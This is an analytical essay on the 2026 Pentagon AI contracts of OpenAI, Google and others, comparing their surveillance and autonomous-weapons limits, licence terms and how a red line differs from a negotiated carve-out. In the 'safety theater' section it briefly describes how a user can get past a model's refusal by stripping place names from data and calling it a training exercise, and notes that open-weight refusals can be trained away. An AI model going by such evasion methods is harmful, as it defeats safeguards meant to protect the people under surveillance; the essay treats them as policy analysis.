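Current law probably allows this, as Amodei had warned. *All Lawful Use*, a 2026 guest post by anonymous writers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, identifies certain kinds of phone location data as the main exception. The Supreme Court protected those kinds in 2018, but agencies have continued to buy location data. The wording that OpenAI published on 28 February would not have changed what was allowed, because it barred "unconstrained monitoring" only to the extent that the listed laws did.

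Employees and outside lawyers noticed this quickly, and on 2 March OpenAI announced two additional sentences. Under the first, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, expressly including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data.

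On an ordinary reading, the new wording forbids the Tulsa query, because the analyst is deliberately using bought data to find out where particular Americans went. If that reading is right, the amended agreement, unlike the original, excludes something the law allows. Bullock called the amendment a significant improvement in the agreement's treatment of surveillance. Carson thought that, if both sides acted in good faith, it would add a needed restriction beyond existing law.

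In comments that thezvi reproduces, Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon general counsel looking for a way round the clause. Because the clause cites FISA, he would argue that "surveillance" has FISA's technical meaning, roughly the interception of communications, so analysing records that the Pentagon has already bought would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are not technical terms in the same way, but both suggest ongoing activity, and the Tulsa query is a single search. He would also point to the odd phrase "the Department understands", which sounds weaker than a plain prohibition.

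The argument from FISA looks like the weakest of these. If analysing bought data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the words about commercially acquired information would have no purpose, and courts are reluctant to read a contract that way. The argument about single searches is more troubling, because an analyst can learn nearly as much from a thousand separate searches as from continuous monitoring, and the published text doesn't define when separate searches become continuous monitoring.

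The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data that came from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans. It could say that it wanted data on the other 97 million and collected the Americans' data incidentally. The government has long defended foreign intelligence programmes this way, and has also maintained that searching data it already holds is not surveillance.

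OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This exclusion matters because those agencies buy a lot of data, but OpenAI quoted no contract wording for it. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another part of the Pentagon to run a search on its behalf.

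It is also puzzling that the Pentagon agreed to the amendment. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* describes a memo to staff, leaked in early March, in which Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused, and within days the Pentagon had accepted a sentence about commercial data from OpenAI. Perhaps the Pentagon's lawyers read OpenAI's sentence as narrower, for the reasons Carson gave. Or perhaps, as Bullock suggested, the Pentagon never cared much about the limits themselves and was mainly angry with Anthropic's leaders. The published text is consistent with either explanation.

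### A second test: the Pentagon changes its policy

The amendment did not change the weapons clause, which depends on a policy that the Pentagon wrote and could change. According to OpenAI's statement, the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to those standards even if it later changed the rules. When a user on X asked which words had this effect, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, pointed to the published paragraph. She wrote that OpenAI had "intended it to mean" the law that applied when the parties signed.

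Howard and Versweyveld think the wording doesn't achieve this. Lawyers normally use a freezing clause to fix the law as of the date of signing, mostly in international investment agreements, and the published text contains nothing like one. The sentence that cites the 2023 directive describes what the directive requires, and they don't think that is enough to make the directive a term of the contract.

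They also rely on Supreme Court cases, which support them to different degrees. In 1871 a railway gave a couple free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the agreement. The case shows that a contract cannot preserve an arrangement that a later law forbids. OpenAI has the reverse problem, because a later policy might permit something it wants the contract to forbid. A customer can lawfully promise to do less than the law allows, so the Pentagon could have made such a promise.

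United States v. Winstar (1996) is closer. Savings banks had agreed to comply with all applicable regulations, and according to Howard and Versweyveld, the Court took this to include later regulations. A court would probably read "applicable law" in OpenAI's contract the same way. But Winstar also left the government exposed to damages when its rule changes broke its promises, so the case does not show that such promises are worthless. The better argument against OpenAI is that the published wording doesn't contain such a promise.

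In June, the White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon issues a looser version, Howard and Versweyveld's reading is that it will determine what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models from the day it takes effect, while OpenAI's reading is that the 2023 version will continue to apply to them. The blogger thezvi, who thinks OpenAI is wrong about the surveillance laws, sees a case for its reading here because the contract cites the directive by date.

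Even if OpenAI is right, it has preserved very little, because the 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. Amodei similarly wrote in his memo that the weapons policy was not "a real constraint" because Hegseth could change it "unilaterally". According to The Decoder, Amodei was referring to a rule requiring a human in the loop before a weapon fires. The directive has never contained that rule, so the constraint is even weaker than he suggested.

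A contract that follows the law can also become stricter when the law does. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. If Congress enacted it, Hegseth could no longer drop the standard by himself, and OpenAI's agreement, unlike a frozen contract, would incorporate the new law without renegotiation. This is an advantage of OpenAI's approach for anyone who expects Congress to tighten the rules, though "appropriate" would be as vague in a statute as it is in the directive.

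### "Minimal refusal rates"

In contract documents released in September 2026, the Pentagon asked for OpenAI models that would seldom refuse its requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract, labelled P00003, that lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to test and refine for the Pentagon. The contract defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", but gives no indication of which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

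The government has given conflicting accounts of whether this was the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the case first confirmed that the document was the executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation. Within days the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. No public report of its release had appeared by early December.

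OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language, had rejected it in a draft, and had signed an agreement without it. The Pentagon said only that the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if an earlier signed version had contained it and had since been replaced. A separate paper, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. It does not show whether that was the text The Intercept received.

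The government now says the released document was a draft, and OpenAI agrees, but neither has produced the contract that would prove it. The 27 February version has a section under the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all of its text. The denials may well be accurate, since agencies do release the wrong file and OpenAI would be taking a considerable risk by lying about a document that a court might yet make public. The episode is firmer evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what OpenAI agreed to.

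Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also have a milder meaning, since a model that declined to summarise a report because it mentioned explosives would be useless to an intelligence analyst. Anthropic advertised that its own Claude Gov models "refuse less" with classified material. But asking for minimal refusal bears on OpenAI's main defence of its agreement, which relies on the model and the software around it to refuse some requests.

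### Technical safeguards and "safety theater"

OpenAI says the contract is only one of several ways it protects its red lines. It runs the models on cloud servers rather than on drones or other devices in the field. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the model's trained refusals and the software, such as classifiers, that screens inputs and outputs. OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government. A contract clause works only if someone notices a breach and acts on it. A filter can stop the request itself, so loose contract wording matters less if the filter is good.

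OpenAI contrasted this with other developers, which it said had weakened their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The contrast seems unfair to Anthropic. According to thezvi, who drew partly on private sources, Claude Gov also had classifiers and trained refusals, and Anthropic engineers helped deploy it.

Amodei gave the opposite assessment in his memo to staff, writing that in military applications such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". A model cannot determine whether a human will review its output before a weapon fires, whether a set of records concerns Americans or foreigners, or whether the people in it consented. A user can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data. In the Tulsa case, an analyst could remove the place names and call the file a training exercise.

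Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just taken over his company's business, and he apologised after the memo leaked (Fortune, 2026). His technical argument doesn't depend on his motives, but it applies to Claude as much as to OpenAI's models, so any developer has a reason to want clear contract wording as well as filters.

OpenAI presents cloud-only deployment as the decisive safeguard for weapons, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. *All Lawful Use* replies that a model on a distant server could steer a weapon just as a human pilot steers a drone from another continent. OpenAI has a point when an enemy jams the connection, since the weapon would lose contact with the model, but otherwise keeping the model in the cloud doesn't rule out autonomous weapons. A model in the cloud could also choose the targets and pass them to simpler software on the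 weapon.

The same writers conclude that OpenAI's red lines could hold only if its filters are allowed to block some lawful uses. It is unclear whether they are. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI has published no wording that lets its safety stack override that permission. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that an "all lawful uses" clause would make it illegal for a developer to build a system that deliberately refused lawful requests. OpenAI apparently believes that the Pentagon will respect its refusals. In September Evans said that OpenAI's tools support national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced".

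OpenAI first cited these safeguards before their terms were complete. On 4 March, four days after the company said it retained full control of its safety stack, its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the safeguards were "still being negotiated", with three months set aside to settle technical and other questions. The Intercept found that the released version of the 27 February amendment provides for OpenAI engineers at combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". Under the amendment, they help government staff install and use the system. If they also have authority to stop a forbidden use, it may be granted in the redacted "System Oversight" section.

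## How do the policies of Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and others compare?

When OpenAI announced its agreement in February 2026, it said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. Google agreed to do classified work two months later, on terms that look weaker than OpenAI's. Most of the Pentagon's other suppliers have published no terms. Outside the United States, and for models that anyone can download, the limits are in licences. Some of these limits have been removed, and others are very hard to enforce.

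### Google's pledge and its removal

Google once had a broader limit than Anthropic or OpenAI has today. It followed a staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of targeting. In 2018 Google's staff petitioned against the company's involvement, several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract. Days later the company published a set of AI principles, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* recounts.

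Google's principles listed "AI applications we will not pursue": weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. Google promised to proceed with other technologies likely to cause harm only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

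Google's pledge was already a partial limit. The company said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also left room for argument, because nobody builds a general-purpose model mainly to injure people. A targeting system built on such a model would have been harder to defend, because the pledge also covered a technology's "implementation". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not explain how anyone would hold the company to the pledge.

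Still, the pledge seems to have cost Google money. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, writes that the principles led the company to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the Gemini models, left over the 2026 agreement.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of banned AI uses. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, retained Google's promise to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 that test applied to harms the bans did not cover, but after the change it applied to everything, including weapons.

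Google justified dropping its bans by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies needed to lead in a global competition. The first reason has some force, because a company can decline a project like Maven more easily than it can police every use of a model. But it supports rewriting the bans as rules for customers, which is roughly what Anthropic's usage policy does. The competition argument explains why Google would want more military work, but not why it needed to drop its ban on surveillance that violated international norms.

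Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Turner disputes this, and the two texts support him. He also argues that a principle is something a company commits to beforehand so that it can't talk itself out of the commitment later. A promise to weigh benefits against risks commits Google only to a procedure, which could approve almost anything.

Google's other public rules don't fill the gap. Its current *AI Principles* call for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law. Its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has four headings, which cover illegal activity, security, violent or otherwise harmful content, and misinformation. None addresses military customers. 9to5Google noted that Google may make exceptions to the policy where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. Google's *Progress Report*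 (2026) describes monitoring after launch for misuse of consumer products, which don't include classified military networks.

### Google's classified agreement

Google accepted the Pentagon's standard before it did any classified work with Gemini. In December 2025, Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified office work. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Google and xAI both agreed to an "all lawful use" clause and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI also accepted the clause when it joined the platform, but it supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its usual guardrails.

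The classified agreement followed on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google confirmed that it had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Gemini. Google has not published the text, so the publicly known wording comes from press reports, beginning with one in The Information.

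The agreement permits "any lawful government purpose". The two familiar exclusions appear in a single sentence, quoted by The Next Web. Under it, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons are both purposes for which Gemini "should not be used", and the weapons exclusion extends to choosing targets. Both exclusions apply only where "appropriate human oversight and control" is lacking.

This sentence mentions target selection, so in that respect it covers more than Anthropic's weapons limit. It would arguably apply to software that drew up a target list nobody properly checked, even if a person then fired the weapon. But it may cover less in another respect, because the condition about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. The Pentagon could then use Gemini to watch the whole population as long as somebody supervised the process.

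The scope of the sentence hardly matters, though, if it isn't binding. Its "should not" expresses a preference and doesn't create a duty, as "shall not" would. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the agreement also denies Google any right to control or veto the government's operational decisions. The agreement commits Google to adjusting its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reads this commitment as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's does not.

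OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own filters, while Google gave up discretion over its own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI policy, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That evidence is uneven because OpenAI chose which paragraphs of its contract to publish, whereas details of Google's were leaked. Bullock warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances. OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer other companies the same terms. If the Pentagon agreed, Google may have accepted weaker wording than it could have had, but the Pentagon may never have made the offer.

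Google has a reasonable case for signing an "any lawful use" contract. Hassabis argues that the company needs to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. By April, Google had also seen the government label Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing. And the contract doesn't oblige Google to build whatever the Pentagon wants. On the day the agreement became public, Bloomberg reported that Google had quietly dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. Turner, who is otherwise mostly critical of the company's conduct, takes this as a sign that its internal ethics review can sometimes stop a project.

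Google still seems to have a limit, but it applies to what Google builds to order, not to what customers do with Gemini. The February 2025 post had already said Google would consider whether an engagement needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology. Google can keep this limit even under an "any lawful use" clause, because it doesn't need a contract to decline a contest. But a general-purpose model makes bespoke work less necessary, which weakens the limit. Turner adds that Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of a use it never hears about, and the Pentagon doesn't have to tell it if Gemini helped choose a target.

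### What the staff could do about it

Staff pressure had produced the 2018 pledge, and some employees tried again in 2026. About 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control but allowed missile defence. Turner also proposed a review body under the chief scientist to advise on contracts, and a yearly report to AI staff listing any times management overrode that body. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who Turner says never evaluated it.

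More than 580 employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, and Google signed the agreement the same day. The letter eventually gathered around a thousand signatures. Management replied in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military. According to Nolan, the protest carried less weight than in 2018 because layoffs had made staff easier to ignore, the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise, and competitors had already accepted similar terms. Refusing was also riskier than in 2018, when Google gave up one contract, because by 2026 it had reason to fear a designation that could hurt its other business.

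The protest had an unintended effect. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because they remembered Maven and had noticed how many Google researchers signed the Anthropic brief. They worried that the company might agree and later back out. This is some evidence that the Pentagon takes employees seriously as a constraint, even when their own management doesn't.

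Several people have left Google. In June, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) covered the departure of René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Dean had left by August, but no public information connects his departure to the agreement.

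Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind signed a separate pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks anyone who signed it and still builds Gemini for the Pentagon should explain how the two are consistent, renounce the pledge, or resign. A signatory might answer that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, but that would be more convincing if Google had kept a way to find out what the Pentagon does with the model.

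### The agreements of 1 May 2026

Four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks and added an eighth within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The eight were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection AI.

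The public knows very little about what these companies agreed to. In its press release, quoted in PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*, the Pentagon permits "lawful operational use", lists broad purposes such as helping "warfighter decision-making", and says that having many suppliers prevents "AI vendor lock". It mentions no excluded uses there.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's 6 July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth indicates what outsiders can't tell about the agreements (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether any company had received narrower language than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's February wording still applied in May.

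Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to terms similar to those of OpenAI, xAI and Google. But "lawful operational use" is the Pentagon's summary of the terms, and it also covers OpenAI's contract, which contains at least one sentence that may restrict use more than the law does. Other companies may have obtained a similar restriction without disclosing it. It seems more likely that most of them didn't ask for one, since a company that had won a restriction would have an obvious reason to tell its staff and customers.

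The companies also sell different things, so a limit would mean something different for each of them.

xAI makes its own model, Grok, and is the simplest case. It agreed to classified use in February, before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its public usage policy tells customers to obey the law and forbids developing weapons of mass destruction, but has no rule against military work. Nothing suggests that xAI sought an exclusion for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

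Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud servers that often host other companies' models. A limit in a cloud provider's terms could therefore apply to many models at once, including those whose developers set no limits. Microsoft has one rule that might work this way, a ban on mass surveillance of civilians, and it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit under that rule in 2025. It also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, something Turner had unsuccessfully urged Google to do. It is unknown whether the surveillance rule applies to Microsoft's classified work for the Pentagon. The public has no comparable information about Amazon or Oracle.

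Nvidia mainly sells chips, which, unlike AI models, can't refuse requests. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August about fully autonomous drones whose guidance software ran on Nvidia processors. Nvidia could decline to sell to a particular customer, but it has little control over which software runs on a processor after the sale.

Reflection AI is the most unusual company on the list because it had not publicly released a model by the date of Warren's letter. The Pentagon had therefore agreed to deploy a product whose usage rules, if it had any, outsiders could not read.

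### Meta's licence

Meta was not among the eight. It entered military work differently because it publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without Meta's help.

Since Llama 2 in 2023, Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models has forbidden their use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On paper, this prohibition is much broader than any limit Anthropic defended in 2026. In November 2024, Meta announced that US government agencies working on defence and national security, and the contractors that support them, could use Llama anyway. It named Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI among its partners. The exception also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 Meta extended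 it to more allies in Europe and Asia and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

In its exception for governments, Anthropic told approved agencies which uses remained forbidden. Meta announced which governments it would allow, but published no list of forbidden military uses for them. The Brazilian air force would therefore breach Meta's policy by planning an air strike with Llama, but the American air force apparently would not.

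The policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still bans military use, so the exception depends on Meta's announcements and whatever it has agreed with particular users. Each downloaded model remains under the licence it was released with. If Meta offers a model only through its own servers, its terms of service apply, and Meta can close the accounts of users who break them.

The licence can do little against a determined user. Days before Meta announced the exception, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had taken a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on military dialogues. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for intelligence work and support for operational decisions. Meta said any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy.

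To enforce the licence, Meta would first have to learn of the breach. A downloaded model sends no record of its use back to its developer, and Meta's critics learned of ChatBIT only because the researchers published a paper. Meta would then need a court with power over the user, and a Chinese military institute is unlikely to obey an American injunction. Winning would not help much either, because Meta can't delete the copies. Anyone who holds the weights can also train away the model's refusals, probably at a small fraction of the original training cost.

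The licence's ban on military use still had some effect on cautious firms in countries where Meta could sue, though almost none on the army Washington worried about most. A company like Lockheed Martin, which can be sued in the US and has a reputation to protect, doesn't usually build a product on software it has no permission to use, which is probably why the exception was worth announcing. A military ban in an open-weight licence therefore tends to restrain the developer's own side, which gives Meta a fair argument for the exception. But that argument doesn't justify leaving out limits on particular uses, because the same contractors would probably have obeyed those too.

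### Mistral and DeepSeek

The French company Mistral has embraced defence work. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German firm that makes strike drones and military software, to develop AI models for defence. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving its services access to Mistral's models, hosted on French-controlled infrastructure. Neither announcement listed any excluded military uses.

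Many of Mistral's open models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict how the software is used, so anyone, including an army, may put such a model in a weapon without asking Mistral. Mistral can set terms for its hosted services, but the French agreement is partly meant to keep the ministry from depending on a supplier's servers. Running the models on its own infrastructure protects the ministry from a foreign company switching them off, but it also leaves Mistral with little or no view of how the ministry uses them.

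The Chinese developer DeepSeek once had the broadest ban on military use of any company discussed here. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 under its own model licence, which prohibited using the model "for military use in any way". A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, another standard licence that doesn't restrict what a model is used for, and it adopted the same licence for later versions of V3. DeepSeek dropped the ban without any announcement about military policy. It may simply have wanted a licence that programmers already knew and trusted.

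Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices named DeepSeek's models, and that the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that used them. Neither would breach the MIT licence. Keeping the old licence might not have changed much, since Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work and a private company has few ways to refuse the army. Even so, the switch shows that a developer can drop a limit that exists only in a licence. No customer had to demand its removal, and people who read only the announcement of a new model would not have noticed.

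### The policies side by side

The table shows the policies as of early December 2026. "None known" means no exclusion for military customers is public, though a private contract may still contain one.

| Developer | Uses excluded | Where the limit is written | Does it yield to "all lawful uses"? | Who can change it | What is unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Fully autonomous weapons; mass domestic surveillance | Usage policy terms for government customers, and contracts | No; Anthropic refused the clause and lost its Pentagon business | Anthropic for its policy; both parties for a contract | What counts as "mass"; the draft that was "very close" in March |
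| OpenAI | Mass domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions | Published contract excerpts and a company statement | Mostly; the added sentences on surveillance may go beyond the law | Both parties; in practice the Pentagon alone where a clause follows its policy | Most of the contract, including the section on oversight |
| Google | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, as uses that "should not" occur | Classified agreement, partly quoted in the press | Yes | Both parties for the agreement; Google alone for its principles | The full text; which filters Google has changed |
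| xAI | None known for the Pentagon; weapons of mass destruction for the public | Public usage policy | Yes | xAI for its public policy | The classified terms |
| Microsoft | Mass surveillance of civilians | Company terms | Unclear | Microsoft for its general terms | Whether the rule applies to classified work |
| Amazon and Oracle | None known | No public document on the Pentagon's use | Apparently nothing to yield | Unknown | The classified terms |
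| Nvidia | None known | No public document on the Pentagon's use | Apparently nothing to yield | Unknown | What it supplies, and on what terms |
| Reflection AI | None known | No public document on the Pentagon's use | Apparently nothing to yield | Unknown | The terms, and which model they cover |
| Meta | All military use and espionage, except by the United States and approved allies | Llama licences; the exception is in announcements | For approved governments, apparently yes | Meta for new releases; it cannot recall downloaded copies | Any terms agreed with particular governments |
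| Mistral | None in its Apache-licensed models | Licence; the French agreement is not public | Nothing to yield in the open models | Mistral for new releases; both parties for the French agreement | Whether the French agreement excludes anything |
| DeepSeek | None in its MIT-licensed models; all military use under its older licence | Licence | Nothing to yield in the newer models | DeepSeek for new releases | Any arrangement with the Chinese military |

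## How can a red line be told from a negotiated carve-out?

OpenAI and Anthropic both call their limits red lines, so the label doesn't help much. In the strict sense, a red line is a use the developer says it will not permit whatever the customer offers. A negotiated carve-out is an excluded use whose scope the developer negotiated with one customer, and the two can renegotiate it. The same sentence in a contract could be either, and anyone relying on it needs to know which, because a carve-out may not survive the next renewal.

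Six questions help to tell them apart:

- Did the developer state the limit before the bargain? A limit that first appears during the talks may only be an opening position.
- Does it bind all customers? If somebody else can buy the excluded use, the developer's objection is to the buyer or the price.
- Can the developer or the customer waive it?
- Does the reason for it depend on facts that may change?
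- Has the developer given up business to keep it? This is probably the most informative question, since a refusal that costs money is hard to fake.
- Can outsiders see it change? A developer can drop a hidden limit without having to explain itself.

A limit can fail one of these tests for innocent reasons. For example, if a customer thinks of a dangerous use that nobody had considered, the developer can only object to it during the talks.

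### Why bright lines help in bargaining

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why some positions are easier to hold than others. He asked a group of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person could expect the other to think of the booth, though many other places would have been just as good for meeting. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, and he thought bargains also tend to settle at focal points, such as a round number or a river. The other side knows that a negotiator who retreats past one has no obvious place to stop next.

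In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argues that two armies can keep to "no gas" without discussing it, but "some gas" requires them to agree on how much, where and against whom. The rule "no fully autonomous weapons" has some of the same simplicity, which "autonomous weapons where appropriate" lacks.

The Pentagon's demand, "all lawful uses", was also a focal point because it is short, is the same for every supplier, and needs no list of scenarios. Few compromises between that clause and Anthropic's two flat exclusions were stable. When the Pentagon offered compromise wording, Anthropic said it came with legalese that would let the safeguards "be disregarded at will", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, rejected Anthropic's attempt to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones.

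Schelling also showed that a bargainer can gain by arranging to lose something if he gives way. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house that nobody else wants for more than $15,000. If he first makes a binding bet of $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller's best remaining option is to accept $16,000. A public promise works in a similar way, with reputation as the stake. In January 2026, during the talks, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. Whatever his motive, the essay made it harder for him to sign the Pentagon's clause. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth bound himself too, writing on 27 February that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered and will never waver". Schelling had warned that both sides could commit themselves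 to incompatible positions in this way and then be unable to reach a deal that both might have preferred.

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow argued that the difference is whether the law gets its content before people act, when lawmakers write a rule, or afterwards, when a judge works out what a standard required. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, and the extra work is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. "Appropriate levels of human judgment", the test in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, is a standard. A developer selling to a classified customer has an extra reason to prefer rules, because someone has to judge later whether the customer's conduct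 met a standard, and a court may never learn of that conduct.

### What a bright line costs

Rules go wrong in cases their authors didn't foresee. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who couldn't be sure whether a train was coming had to stop, get out and look. Seven years later it heard the case of a driver whose view was blocked by parked boxcars. Getting out would have been useless and possibly dangerous, because a train could have arrived while he walked back to his seat. Justice Benjamin Cardozo limited the rule and warned courts against turning standards of behaviour into fixed rules.

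Michael's case against Anthropic's terms has the same form. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he described hundreds of drones descending on a sleeping base at night, too many for a human to fight off, and a defence system that could use AI and a laser to destroy them. By his account, Anthropic's team was persuaded and granted an exception. He then went through more scenarios until he lost patience and told them he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department". The argument is good because a rule that left those soldiers undefended would be a bad rule, and Anthropic evidently agreed.

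Each exception also creates a new boundary to dispute. If a model may direct a laser at incoming drones, someone will ask whether it may also target the truck that launched them. Michael's other example was Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, in which weapons in orbit would have about 90 seconds to pick out a real warhead from decoys and hit it. He said Anthropic was amenable to that as well. Such a system would choose and attack its own targets, so an exception for missile defence could cover some of the most ambitious autonomous weapons the Pentagon plans to build.

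A dispute over what a limit covers can hurt a developer even when nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, under two statutes. It won in the District Court in August and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in September. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied partly on a dispute over whether the contractual limits barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The judges wrote that this dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The District Court, however, had found that the record didn't reveal what the Anthropic executive who raised the matter was worried about, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael himself called the use "clearly permitted"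 in his memorandum. If he was right, the limits never applied to the operation, but uncertainty about their scope still counted against Anthropic.

The Pentagon accepts at least one bright line. A senior defence official told reporters that a human stays in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026). The official mentioned no exception for emergencies, though nuclear war is the standard example of a decision that must be made in minutes. The Pentagon seems to object less to rigid rules than to a supplier writing them.

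### What Anthropic's two limits have in common

Both limits existed before the dispute, and the Pentagon accepted them in July 2025, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. But Anthropic's bans were broader in 2024, and the words "fully" and "mass" mark where it stopped narrowing them, so negotiation partly determined exactly where each line falls.

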